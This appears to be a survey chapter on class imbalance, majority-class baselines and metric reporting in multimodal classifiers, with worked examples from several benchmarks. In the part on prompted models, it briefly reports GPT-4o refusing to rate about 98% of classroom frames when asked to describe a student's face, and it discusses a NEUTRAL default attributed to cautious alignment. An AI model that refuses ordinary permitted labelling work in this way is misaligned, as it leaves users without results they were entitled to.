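Two of the intensive-care conditions are almost equally rare in the training data, with 625 patients for acute cerebrovascular disease and 562 for gastrointestinal haemorrhage (bleeding in the digestive tract). With class weights, however, MedFuse's AUROC is 0.871 for the first and 0.656 for the second. Lowering the threshold would therefore find many of the cerebrovascular cases with a moderate number of false alarms, but it would help much less with detecting the haemorrhages. The two conditions have similar class priors and numbers of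 examples, so neither factor explains the difference. The records and X-rays probably contain clearer signs of cerebrovascular disease.

This comparison does not show whether more examples of haemorrhage would help. To find out, researchers can train the model on increasingly large portions of the data and check whether its AUROC is still rising when they use all of it. They can also compare recall on the training items with recall on new ones. Much higher recall on the training items suggests that the model has memorised its few rare examples, as Mustapha and colleagues concluded about their networks.

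Li hypothesizes that the low recalls on DAiSEE come from a shortage of clear examples, and says this needs testing on other datasets. Only 100 clips are labeled with the highest level of confusion and 87 with the highest level of frustration, and 79% of the clips counted as frustrated are labeled with only the mildest level above absent. A lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, because EfficientNetB7+LSTM has 167 times as many parameters as Li's own network and detects no more confusion. But this comparison does not rule out another explanation, that mild frustration may hardly show on a student's face. Li notes that the original annotators agreed only moderately about it. If the labels are unreliable, collecting more clips in the same way may not help much.

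## Audits of prompted multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can classify items without any training on the dataset. The user describes the labels in a prompt and attaches the item, and the model returns a label. Unlike a trained classifier, the model has no information about which label is most common unless the prompt reveals it or the model's original training data included the dataset. If the model keeps giving the majority label anyway, the likely cause is that the label it tends to give when the evidence is weak happens to be the most common one.

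A model's default answer matches the majority class only by coincidence, so the same default can look good on one dataset and bad on another. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, asked five models to rate engagement from 0 to 3 in single frames from 300 DAiSEE clips, each showing one student, and in 1,168 photographs of whole classrooms from the SCB dataset. One small model, BLIP-VQA, answered level 2 for every SCB photograph with all three prompts, and for every DAiSEE frame with one of them. Levels 2 and 3 each made up 35.3% of the DAiSEE sample, so this constant answer had the same accuracy as the majority-class baseline. In SCB, 33.6% of the photographs were level 2 and 54.5% were level 3, so the same answer scored 21 points below the baseline.

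The researchers' software can also supply a default rating. One prompt asked models to describe the student's face before giving a rating, and GPT-4o refused for about 98% of the DAiSEE frames. The software recorded each refusal as level 2. GPT-4o's accuracy with this prompt was 36.0%, its highest on DAiSEE and slightly above the baseline, although it had rated almost none of the frames. With the other two prompts, it rated between 82% and 95% of the frames level 1 and scored 27.7% and 32.3%. Rating every frame level 1 would have scored 28%.

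A model that collapses under one prompt may still be capable of the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 64.9% accurate on SCB when the prompt described typical behaviour at each level. When prompted to describe the scene before rating it, the model matched BLIP-VQA exactly on all four scores, so it almost certainly gave level 2 every time. GPT-4o reached 67.9% on SCB with the first prompt, 13 points above the baseline.

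### The MIDA deception benchmark

Kang and colleagues tested twelve models on their Werewolf recordings, in a task called MIDA (Multimodal Interactive Deception Assessment). Before the discussion starts, some players secretly look at or swap role cards. An utterance is TRUE if it agrees with what the speaker knows, FALSE if it contradicts it, and NEUTRAL if it can't be judged either way from what the speaker knows, as with questions, guesses and opinions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these labels using the rules and a handmade record of each game's secret moves. People checked a fifth of the main set and agreed with 96.6% of the labels.

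The tested models received the rules, the conversation so far and the current utterance, but not the players' roles. The task definition also includes pictures and sound, but the main scores for at least two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL, are based on text alone. Kang and colleagues queried the commercial models between August 2025 and January 2026, and several of those models date from 2024.

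The main set has 819 utterances from games between novices, and 84.5% of them are NEUTRAL. Kang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the 127 TRUE and FALSE utterances alone:

| Method | Accuracy on TRUE/FALSE utterances | Average recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always NEUTRAL | 0% | 33.3% | 30.5% |
| Guessing evenly among the labels | 33.1% | about 33% | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.7% | 35.6% | 35.2% |
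| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 47.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 46.7% | 34.2% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly labelled only 6 of the 127 TRUE and FALSE utterances, and its average recall was barely above the prior-only level of 33.3%. GPT-4o labelled 35 of the 127 correctly and had the highest average recall of the twelve models.

Defaulting to one label can make a model look better when it has become worse. When Kang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, its overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, but its accuracy on TRUE and FALSE utterances fell from 39.4% to 13.4%, or from 50 correct labels to 17. Without the conversation, the model had less evidence that a player was lying or telling the truth, and it probably chose NEUTRAL more often. Macro-F1 fell by only 2.4 points, so it also barely reflected the loss of two-thirds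 of the correct TRUE and FALSE labels.

Adding inputs did not help either. With the speaker's face, body and voice all included, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TRUE and FALSE utterances was 15.0%, and its average recall was 30.8%, below the prior-only level. In another test, requiring the model to describe the speaker's face before judging the utterance raised overall accuracy by 8.0 points but lowered accuracy on TRUE and FALSE utterances by 7.1 points.

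Kang and colleagues' most consistent remedy was a running record of what each player knew and had claimed. It improved every reported score for both models they tried it on, but the gain on TRUE and FALSE utterances was 2.3 points for each model, or only three utterances out of 127.

Defaulting to NEUTRAL works for questions and remarks with no persuasive purpose, but it fails when players declare their own role. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues report that 3.8% of these declarations are NEUTRAL and 77.4% are TRUE. The models averaged 15.7% accuracy on them, so always answering TRUE would have been almost five times as accurate.

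### Checking MIDA's accuracies

The overall accuracies that Kang and colleagues report put all twelve models below the 84.5% baseline, with Qwen2.5-VL the highest at 76.4%. But these accuracies are incompatible with the other scores in the same table. GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 74.0% would mean about 606 correct labels. Of these, 35 were for TRUE and FALSE utterances, which leaves 571 of the 692 NEUTRAL ones and 121 misses. Even if GPT-4o never gave NEUTRAL wrongly, its F1 for that label could not exceed

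2 × 571 / (2 × 571 + 121) = 0.904.

The reported value is 0.924.

GPT-4o's other scores do agree with one another. The counts below are a reconstruction, and they reproduce its reported precision, recall and F1 scores to within a tenth of a percentage point:

| Label | Utterances with this label | Times GPT-4o gave it | Times GPT-4o was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUTRAL | 692 | 720 | 652 |
| TRUE | 101 | 58 | 25 |
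| FALSE | 26 | 41 | 10 |

These counts give an accuracy of 83.9%, only five correct utterances below the baseline. The same method gives about 84% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (reported as 71.7%) and about 77% for GPT-4o-mini (reported as 66.3%). Qwen2.5-VL's scores suggest an accuracy of 87% to 89%, which would be above the baseline. That estimate is less reliable because the model's three F1 scores average 47.3%, while its reported macro-F1 is 48.8%. The reported accuracies therefore do not establish that every model was worse than always answering NEUTRAL.

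The reconstruction also casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' conclusion that even the strongest models are heavily biased toward NEUTRAL. Claude 3.5 Haiku does fit this description, giving the label about 793 times. But GPT-4o gave it only 4% more often than it occurs, and GPT-4o-mini gave it about 620 times, less often than it occurs. GPT-4o's problem was that it gave the label to the wrong utterances. It labelled 68 of the 127 TRUE and FALSE utterances NEUTRAL, and 40 NEUTRAL utterances TRUE or FALSE.

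Even Haiku's few TRUE and FALSE labels were not random. It gave one of them to about 10% of the utterances whose correct label was TRUE or FALSE, compared with 2% of the NEUTRAL ones. It could therefore distinguish, to some extent, which remarks made a checkable claim, though it rarely judged the claim correctly.

Kang and colleagues attribute the preference for NEUTRAL to cautious alignment, the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Under the prompt, NEUTRAL is the correct answer if an utterance's truthfulness "cannot be determined based on the speaker's known information". A model has no access to the speaker's role, so it may choose NEUTRAL when it cannot itself tell whether the speaker is lying. Asking separately whether the utterance makes a factual claim and whether the model can tell if the speaker is lying would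 help distinguish the two explanations.

A model can achieve high accuracy on TRUE and FALSE utterances by favouring TRUE. Llama-3-8B's 68.5% is the highest of the twelve, but its F1 for FALSE is zero, so all 87 utterances it labelled correctly were TRUE. At least 87 of the 127 utterances must therefore be TRUE, and always answering TRUE would score at least 68.5% without using the inputs, or about 80% if the reconstruction is right. Guessing evenly among the three labels also beats GPT-4o on this measure, although GPT-4o's average recall is 19 points higher.

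### Friends or strangers

A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class test gets only 50% accuracy, but this default can still distort other scores. For example, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 for "yes". In the 2023 POPE test, models answer whether an object is present in a picture. The test includes a "yes-ratio", the share of questions a model answers with "yes", which exposes such a default.

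*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for each answer. The benchmark uses recordings of 96 pairs of people. Half of the pairs already knew each other. Every pair discusses the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic reveals little about whether they know each other. A model has to decide whether a pair are familiar or strangers from a 20-second transcript, sound clip or video with sound. About 90 people did the same task for each type of input.

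Girard and colleagues ran the models in July 2026, so the results include much newer models than MIDA. The table below shows some of these results, along with the majority vote of the human judges. The last two columns, calculated from the recalls, show what accuracy would be with a different mix of pairs.

| Judge and input | Recall, familiar | Recall, strangers | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy if 90% were strangers | Accuracy if 90% were familiar |
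|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human vote, video | 70.2% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, video | 41.7% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, sound | 81.2% | 45.8% | 63.5% | 49.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, transcript | 14.6% | 89.6% | 52.1% | 82.1% | 22.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1, video | 10.4% | 95.8% | 53.1% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| Voxtral Mini, sound | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
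| Always "strangers" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Muse Spark would appear 13 points more accurate than the human vote if 90% of the pairs were strangers, and would be more than 50 points less accurate if 90% were familiar. Its ability to tell the two groups apart would be the same in both cases.

Girard and colleagues separate this ability from the default with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of familiar pairs that a judge labels "familiar", let *F* be the share of strangers it gives the same label, and let *z* convert a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

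*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

A prior-only classifier has *H* = *F*, so its *d*′ is zero. The criterion *c* is positive if a judge leans towards "strangers" and negative if it leans towards "familiar". With video, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the human vote have almost the same *d*′, 1.12 and 1.16 (both include a small correction for extreme shares), but their criteria are 0.77 and 0.06. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, a judge with a *d*′ of 1.12 and no lean would be about 71% accurate. Gemini's lean towards "strangers" therefore lowers its accuracy on this benchmark by about four points.

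The size and even the direction of the lean vary so much between models that Girard and colleagues doubt it comes from a learned assumption that people recorded together are usually strangers. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, leans towards "strangers" with video and towards "familiar" with sound alone, and a single assumption would not produce opposite leans. It could still contribute to the lean in text, where most models leaned towards "strangers".

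The sample is small, and each model received only one prompt. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 66.7% runs from 57% to 75%, and only three of the 26 combinations of model, settings and input were individually better than chance. The gaps in recall between classes are often much clearer than the differences in accuracy.

More capable models do not necessarily have weaker defaults. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly from seven models in balanced settings. In many of these settings, a model gave more than 90% of its answers to one option. The imbalance was more severe with images than with text alone, and in models with stronger reasoning. Because the test measures how randomly models choose rather than how well they classify, a model with a strong default might still follow clear evidence.

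### Same or different

A model's default answer can also hide information that the model has already extracted from an image. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 670 questions about whether two things in photographs had the same colour or material. The right answer was "different" for 502 questions (75%).

Qwen3.5 correctly classified 97.0% of the "different" pairs and 25.6% of the "same" pairs. InternVL3.5 leaned towards "same", correctly classifying 51.8% of the "different" pairs and 76.2% of the "same" pairs. Because most pairs were "different", Qwen3.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the eight models, at 79.1%, while InternVL3.5 scored about 58%. If the two classes had been the same size, InternVL3.5 would have been slightly ahead, at 64.0% to 61.3%. Five of the eight models leaned towards "different" and three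 towards "same".

The models also answered inconsistently when the question was reversed. Wu and Latecki asked about each pair twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different. A consistent model would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, but on average the models gave the same answer to both for 31.4% of the pairs.

They then asked each model about one thing at a time, such as the colour of a frisbee and the colour of a dress. A simple rule labelled the pair "same" if the two descriptions matched and "different" otherwise. This gave the right answer to 66.3% of the questions that models had answered wrongly. The models had usually identified the colours or materials correctly, but their direct answers were inconsistent with them.

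Wu and Latecki's method, D³, uses these descriptions where it can and otherwise keeps the model's direct answer. They compared D³ with a correction that uses the test set's own labels to choose the best threshold for each attribute and wording. The accuracies below are for a larger set of 957 comparison questions, which also includes questions about groups of objects. The other columns cover only the original 670.

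| Method | Accuracy, all questions | Same pairs right | Different pairs right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "different" | 76.8% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Direct answers, mean of eight models | 72.4% | 58.0% | 72.2% | 65.1% |
| Thresholds fitted to the test labels | 83.0% | 31.1% | 97.6% | 64.3% |
| D³ | 83.2% | 71.0% | 88.6% | 79.8% |

Always answering "different" beats the models' mean accuracy by more than four points. The fitted thresholds and D³ have almost the same accuracy, but the thresholds achieve it by making the models answer "different" to nearly every pair. This raises overall accuracy on this class mix but slightly lowers the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, whereas D³ raises both measures.

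Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when a model decides while the image is in view. Showing the models enlarged crops of the two things raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so poor visibility was not the main problem. When seven of the models were given back their own descriptions, accuracy was 79.9% with the original image, 86.3% with a plain grey image and 88.1% with no image. This supports their explanation for questions about colour and material, although the models are small and the method only works for questions that can be broken into separate descriptions.

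### The order of the labels

The order in which a prompt lists the labels can change how often a model gives each one. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, gave Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters, an image and a sentence. It had to answer "entailment" if the image showed the sentence to be true, "contradiction" if it showed it to be false, and "neutral" if it did neither. They varied only the order in which the prompt listed the three labels:

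| | Share of the test set | Answers, "entailment" listed first | Answers, "entailment" listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 35.4% | 57.1% | 82.7% |
| Neutral | 25.8% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Contradiction | 38.8% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Accuracy | – | 44.5% | 41.3% |

"Contradiction" is the most common label in the test set, but the model gave it least often with both prompts. Always answering "contradiction" would score 38.8%, and the model beat this majority-class baseline by 5.7 percentage points with one prompt and 2.5 with the other.

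Pitta and colleagues suggest that the second prompt may produce a recency effect, a tendency to choose the option listed last. That could explain the increase from 57.1% to 82.7%, but not why the model gave "entailment" more often than any other label even when the prompt listed it first. The model seems to have had a preference for "entailment" that the order of the labels strengthened or weakened.

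When Pitta and colleagues randomly cropped the images, the share of "neutral" answers to the first prompt rose from 33.4% to 50.8%. Accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the majority-class baseline, although answering "neutral" more often is sensible when evidence is missing.

Across all six possible orders, the model's accuracy averaged 41.0%. It gave the same answer all six times for just under half of the items. Counting an item as correct only if at least four of the six answers were right lowered the score to 33.7%, below the 38.8% that always answering "contradiction" would have scored. After fine-tuning on the dataset, the same model reached 83.3%, so its poor results when prompted were not the limit of what it could learn.

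## Surveys of how results are reported

Li's per-class recalls showed that the most accurate method on DAiSEE missed most clips with confusion. Reviews in several fields suggest that many papers on imbalanced data don't publish such figures.

*Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition* (Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn, 2024) provides the closest count for multimodal work. It reviews 18 studies that used pulse or breathing signals from DEAP, a dataset in which 32 people watched videos and rated their own emotions while sensors recorded their bodies' responses. Splitting these ratings into "high" and "low" leaves the classes imbalanced, yet seven of the 18 studies report accuracy alone, including four of the 15 that used several signals. Ten of those 15 add an F1 score, but seven of the ten don't state which class it refers to, and F1 for the majority class can be high even for a collapsed model.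 Only two studies report macro-F1, and Rahmani and colleagues consider the reporting in the other 16 inadequate for imbalanced data.

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) examined 101 studies that classified emotions in the DEAP dataset from brain activity, after setting aside 13 multimodal papers. Only 38 of the 101 gave F1, precision, recall or a similar measure. *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (2025) lists 28 studies of students' behaviour that describe their metrics. Thirteen report accuracy and, judging by the reference lists, six of these give no F1, precision or recall.

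Reporting seems better in research on detecting mental illness from social media, where about 35 of the 47 studies in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024) use recall, precision, F1 or AUROC. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024) finds that only a minority of studies on sensor-based emotion recognition for autistic people add measures such as sensitivity and specificity (recall for the positive and negative classes, respectively).

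There seems to be no review of multimodal classifiers that counts how many papers give a majority-class baseline or recall for every class.

### Twenty-five years of deception detection

The largest review concerns software that judges from a person's words whether they are lying. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, found 289 reports describing 6,136 models. For 42% of the models, the reports give accuracy but no F1. Loconte and colleagues combined the accuracies of 3,653 models from 161 reports and 97 datasets. These results are for text only, because the review included multimodal studies only if they reported separate results for models trained on text.

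To allow for class imbalance, they fitted a curve relating accuracy to the majority label's share of the items, *m*:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 1.07 + 1.40(*m* − 0.5).

The table shows what it predicts. The figures for 70% and 80% are calculated from the formula.

| Majority label's share | Predicted accuracy | Always the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 77.0% | 60% |
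| 70% | 79.4% | 70% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 90% |

The two columns are equal when the majority class makes up about 82% of the statements. Above that share, the average model is less accurate than a program that gives every statement the majority label. Loconte and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of class imbalance.

It does not follow that the models have learned nothing. When the majority label covers 90% of the items, these three classifiers all have an accuracy of 83.6%:

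| Recall, majority class | Recall, minority class | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| 92.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| 85.9% | 63.0% | 0.49 |
| 83.6% | 83.6% | 0.67 |

The first guesses without using the text. The second is as informative as the average model on balanced data, where an accuracy of 74.4% always means a J of 0.49. Models could therefore fall below the baseline on imbalanced data without becoming less informative. Their developers may even have intended this, for example by using class weights to catch more lies while accepting more false alarms.

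The curve is also least reliable at high imbalance. It predicts only 85% accuracy for a dataset in which every item has the same label, so the true relationship must bend upwards somewhere. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they account for differences between datasets and between reports but not between models within the same report and dataset.

Accuracies from different datasets cannot be compared directly, even after adjusting for class mix. Loconte and colleagues attribute 99.6% of the remaining variation in accuracy to real differences between datasets and reports rather than sampling error. In a second analysis that also accounted for research methods, predicted accuracy was 62.0% for data from offline experiments and 80.5% for data from online ones. Testing a model on a different dataset from its training data lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage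 points.

In this analysis, the predicted accuracy was 12.8% when the labels came from weak evidence, such as people's impressions of who was lying. That is hard to believe, because reversing such a classifier's answers would make it right 87.2% of the time. Loconte and colleagues advise caution, because labels of this kind occur almost only in material gathered from real online sources, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

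A dataset can also contain its own shortcut. About a quarter of the reports used the Deceptive Opinion Spam datasets, which combine genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fake ones written by paid online workers. A model may score well on these datasets by recognising where a review came from.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%. But their search ended with work from 2025, and most of the large language models they included were only prompted, not trained on the task.

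### "The data are imbalanced"

To examine how researchers justify their metrics, Opitz read the overview papers for 42 classification tasks from five years of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. Ten papers gave a formula for the metric. Thirty-one gave no reason for choosing it or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard", and six gave a weak reason. The other five, or 11.9%, gave a sensible reason (Opitz prints 10.9%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of papers).

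The authors he quotes often cite imbalance as a reason for using macro-F1, MCC, or accuracy and macro-F1 together. Imbalance can't settle the choice between them, because it is a property of the dataset, and the right metric depends on what someone wants to know. On the same imbalanced data, one reader may need accuracy, another recall for each class, and a third precision, depending on how they will use the model.

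Some authors give a more specific reason, that every class should count equally. This reason supports average recall better than it supports macro-F1, the most common metric in Opitz's sample, because only macro-F1 changes with the class mix.

The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 contest to label tweets positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall for the three classes lay between 64.0% and 69.8%, while that of one winner ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. Opitz points out that someone who doesn't know what mix of tweets to expect might prefer the fifth system.

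A paper that reports "macro-F1" can leave readers unsure which metric it used, because some authors use the name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall instead of the average of the classes' F1 scores. The two differ most when one class has high precision and low recall and another has the reverse. Suppose a test set has 900 calm clips and 100 distressed ones, and a model labels ten of the calm clips "calm" and everything else "distressed". Its accuracy is 11%. Precision is 100% for "calm" and 10% for "distressed", while recall is 1% and 100%. Both classes have low F1 scores, which average 0.10. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.53, because each average combines one class's high figure with the other's low one.

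This confusion affected a team at SemEval 2023, quoted by Opitz, that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers were averaging precision and recall before computing F1.

### What guidelines ask for

Opitz asks authors to give the formula for their metric and justify choosing it, based on the class mix they expect in use. He recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes, and the variation between classes when there are many. If no single metric has a strong case, he suggests that contest organisers name several winners. Rahmani and colleagues ask for F1 for each class or averaged over classes, along with a statistical significance test. Liu and colleagues say the main metric should depend on the task, the structure of the data and how harmful each kind of error is.

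In medicine, *Metrics Reloaded* recommends ways to validate image-analysis software. In a perspective on that work, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) blame flawed validation for much of the failure of new AI methods to reach clinical practice. They argue that validation is meaningful only if it accounts for the particular clinical task.

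Some authors already report more than accuracy. *MVRS* (2025), which introduces a dataset for recognising emotions in virtual reality, gives precision, recall, F1, kappa and MCC for each emotion, as well as the confusion matrix.

### Rebuilding the confusion matrix

The confusion matrix is the most useful of these, since every metric based on predicted labels can be calculated from it. Readers can infer very little about its contents from accuracy alone, because a model that labels 870 of the 1,000 clips correctly may have recognised all 100 distressed clips or none of them.

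With two classes, a reader can reconstruct the confusion matrix from only four figures: the number of test items in each class and the recall for each class. Model B was tested on 900 calm clips and 100 distressed clips, with recalls of 90% and 60%, so it classified 810 calm clips correctly and 90 incorrectly, and 60 distressed clips correctly and 40 incorrectly. The class sizes also give the majority-class baseline, even if the paper doesn't report it.

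Accuracy and a single F1 score work too, provided that the paper gives the class sizes and names the class that F1 refers to. If a model makes *E* errors in total, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + *E*), so

TP = *E* × F1 / (2(1 − F1)).

For B, this is 130 × 0.48 / (2 × 0.52) = 60, and the class sizes then give the other three cells. F1 for one class completes the matrix when combined with these other figures, though Rahmani and colleagues object that it gives an incomplete picture. If a paper doesn't say which class its F1 is for, two different matrices may fit. The method also requires all the figures to come from the same set of predictions, so it can fail for scores averaged over several people or data splits, as is common in emotion research.

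Counts are better than percentages because rounding adds some uncertainty. A recall of 90%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, could mean that the classifier correctly identified anywhere from 806 to 814 of the 900 calm clips.

With three or more classes, authors need to print the whole confusion matrix, because class sizes, recalls and precisions leave one number undetermined for three classes and 29 for seven. In the reconstruction of GPT-4o's results on MIDA, for example, the model could have labelled anywhere from 0 to 16 FALSE utterances as TRUE.

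The matrix also needs labelled axes, because authors differ on whether the rows hold the true or the predicted classes. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) puts the true classes in the rows. It gives the correct formula for precision, but then describes it as the top-left cell divided by the sum of the first row, which is recall in that layout. Anyone following the description would calculate a precision of 60% for model B's "distressed" labels instead of 40%.

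### What the matrix leaves out

A confusion matrix doesn't show whether the test was sound. In 58 of the 101 studies that Khan, Sweet and colleagues reviewed, the researchers appear to have put segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets. When Khan, Sweet and colleagues did this with DEAP, accuracy rose from about 53% without segments to nearly 100% with 60 segments per recording. They saw a similar rise with randomly labeled signals recorded from a watermelon.

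Metrics designed for imbalanced data don't expose such leaks. In another of their experiments, using the test data to choose a model's input features raised accuracy from 62.2% to 77.4% and balanced accuracy from 59.4% to 75.3%.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, found the same kind of leak in a multimodal benchmark. The benchmark combines 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients with health records, and its models predict eight diagnoses. They measured performance with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. As with F1, the baseline labels every case positive and scores 5*p*/(4*p* + 1) when a share *p* of cases are positive.

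In the original test, the best models using only health records had an average F2 of 0.737, far above the 0.282 for labelling every case positive. But 77% of the test images came from patients whose other images the researchers had used in development, and all of a patient's images had the same labels and health-record values. A lookup table that copied the label from a matching record scored 0.717. On new patients, the health-record models scored 0.322, slightly below the 0.335 for labelling every case positive. Even in the original test, the image-only models scored 0.283, about the same as labelling every case positive. For pneumonia and lung cancer, they flagged almost every X-ray.

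The matrix also leaves out predicted probabilities. When Bui and colleagues kept each patient's images together, the health-record models had a Brier score of 0.162. Always predicting each diagnosis's share of the training data would have scored 0.077, less than half the error.

In their checklist, they therefore ask researchers to split data by patient, include both the all-positive baseline and a lookup table, and trace every label to its source. They also ask for the number of positive patients in each part of the data, since the number of positive images can be misleading. The benchmark has 150 positive images for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, but they come from only 45 patients, or nine in each test set. If each patient counts once, a single patient changes recall by 11 percentage points.
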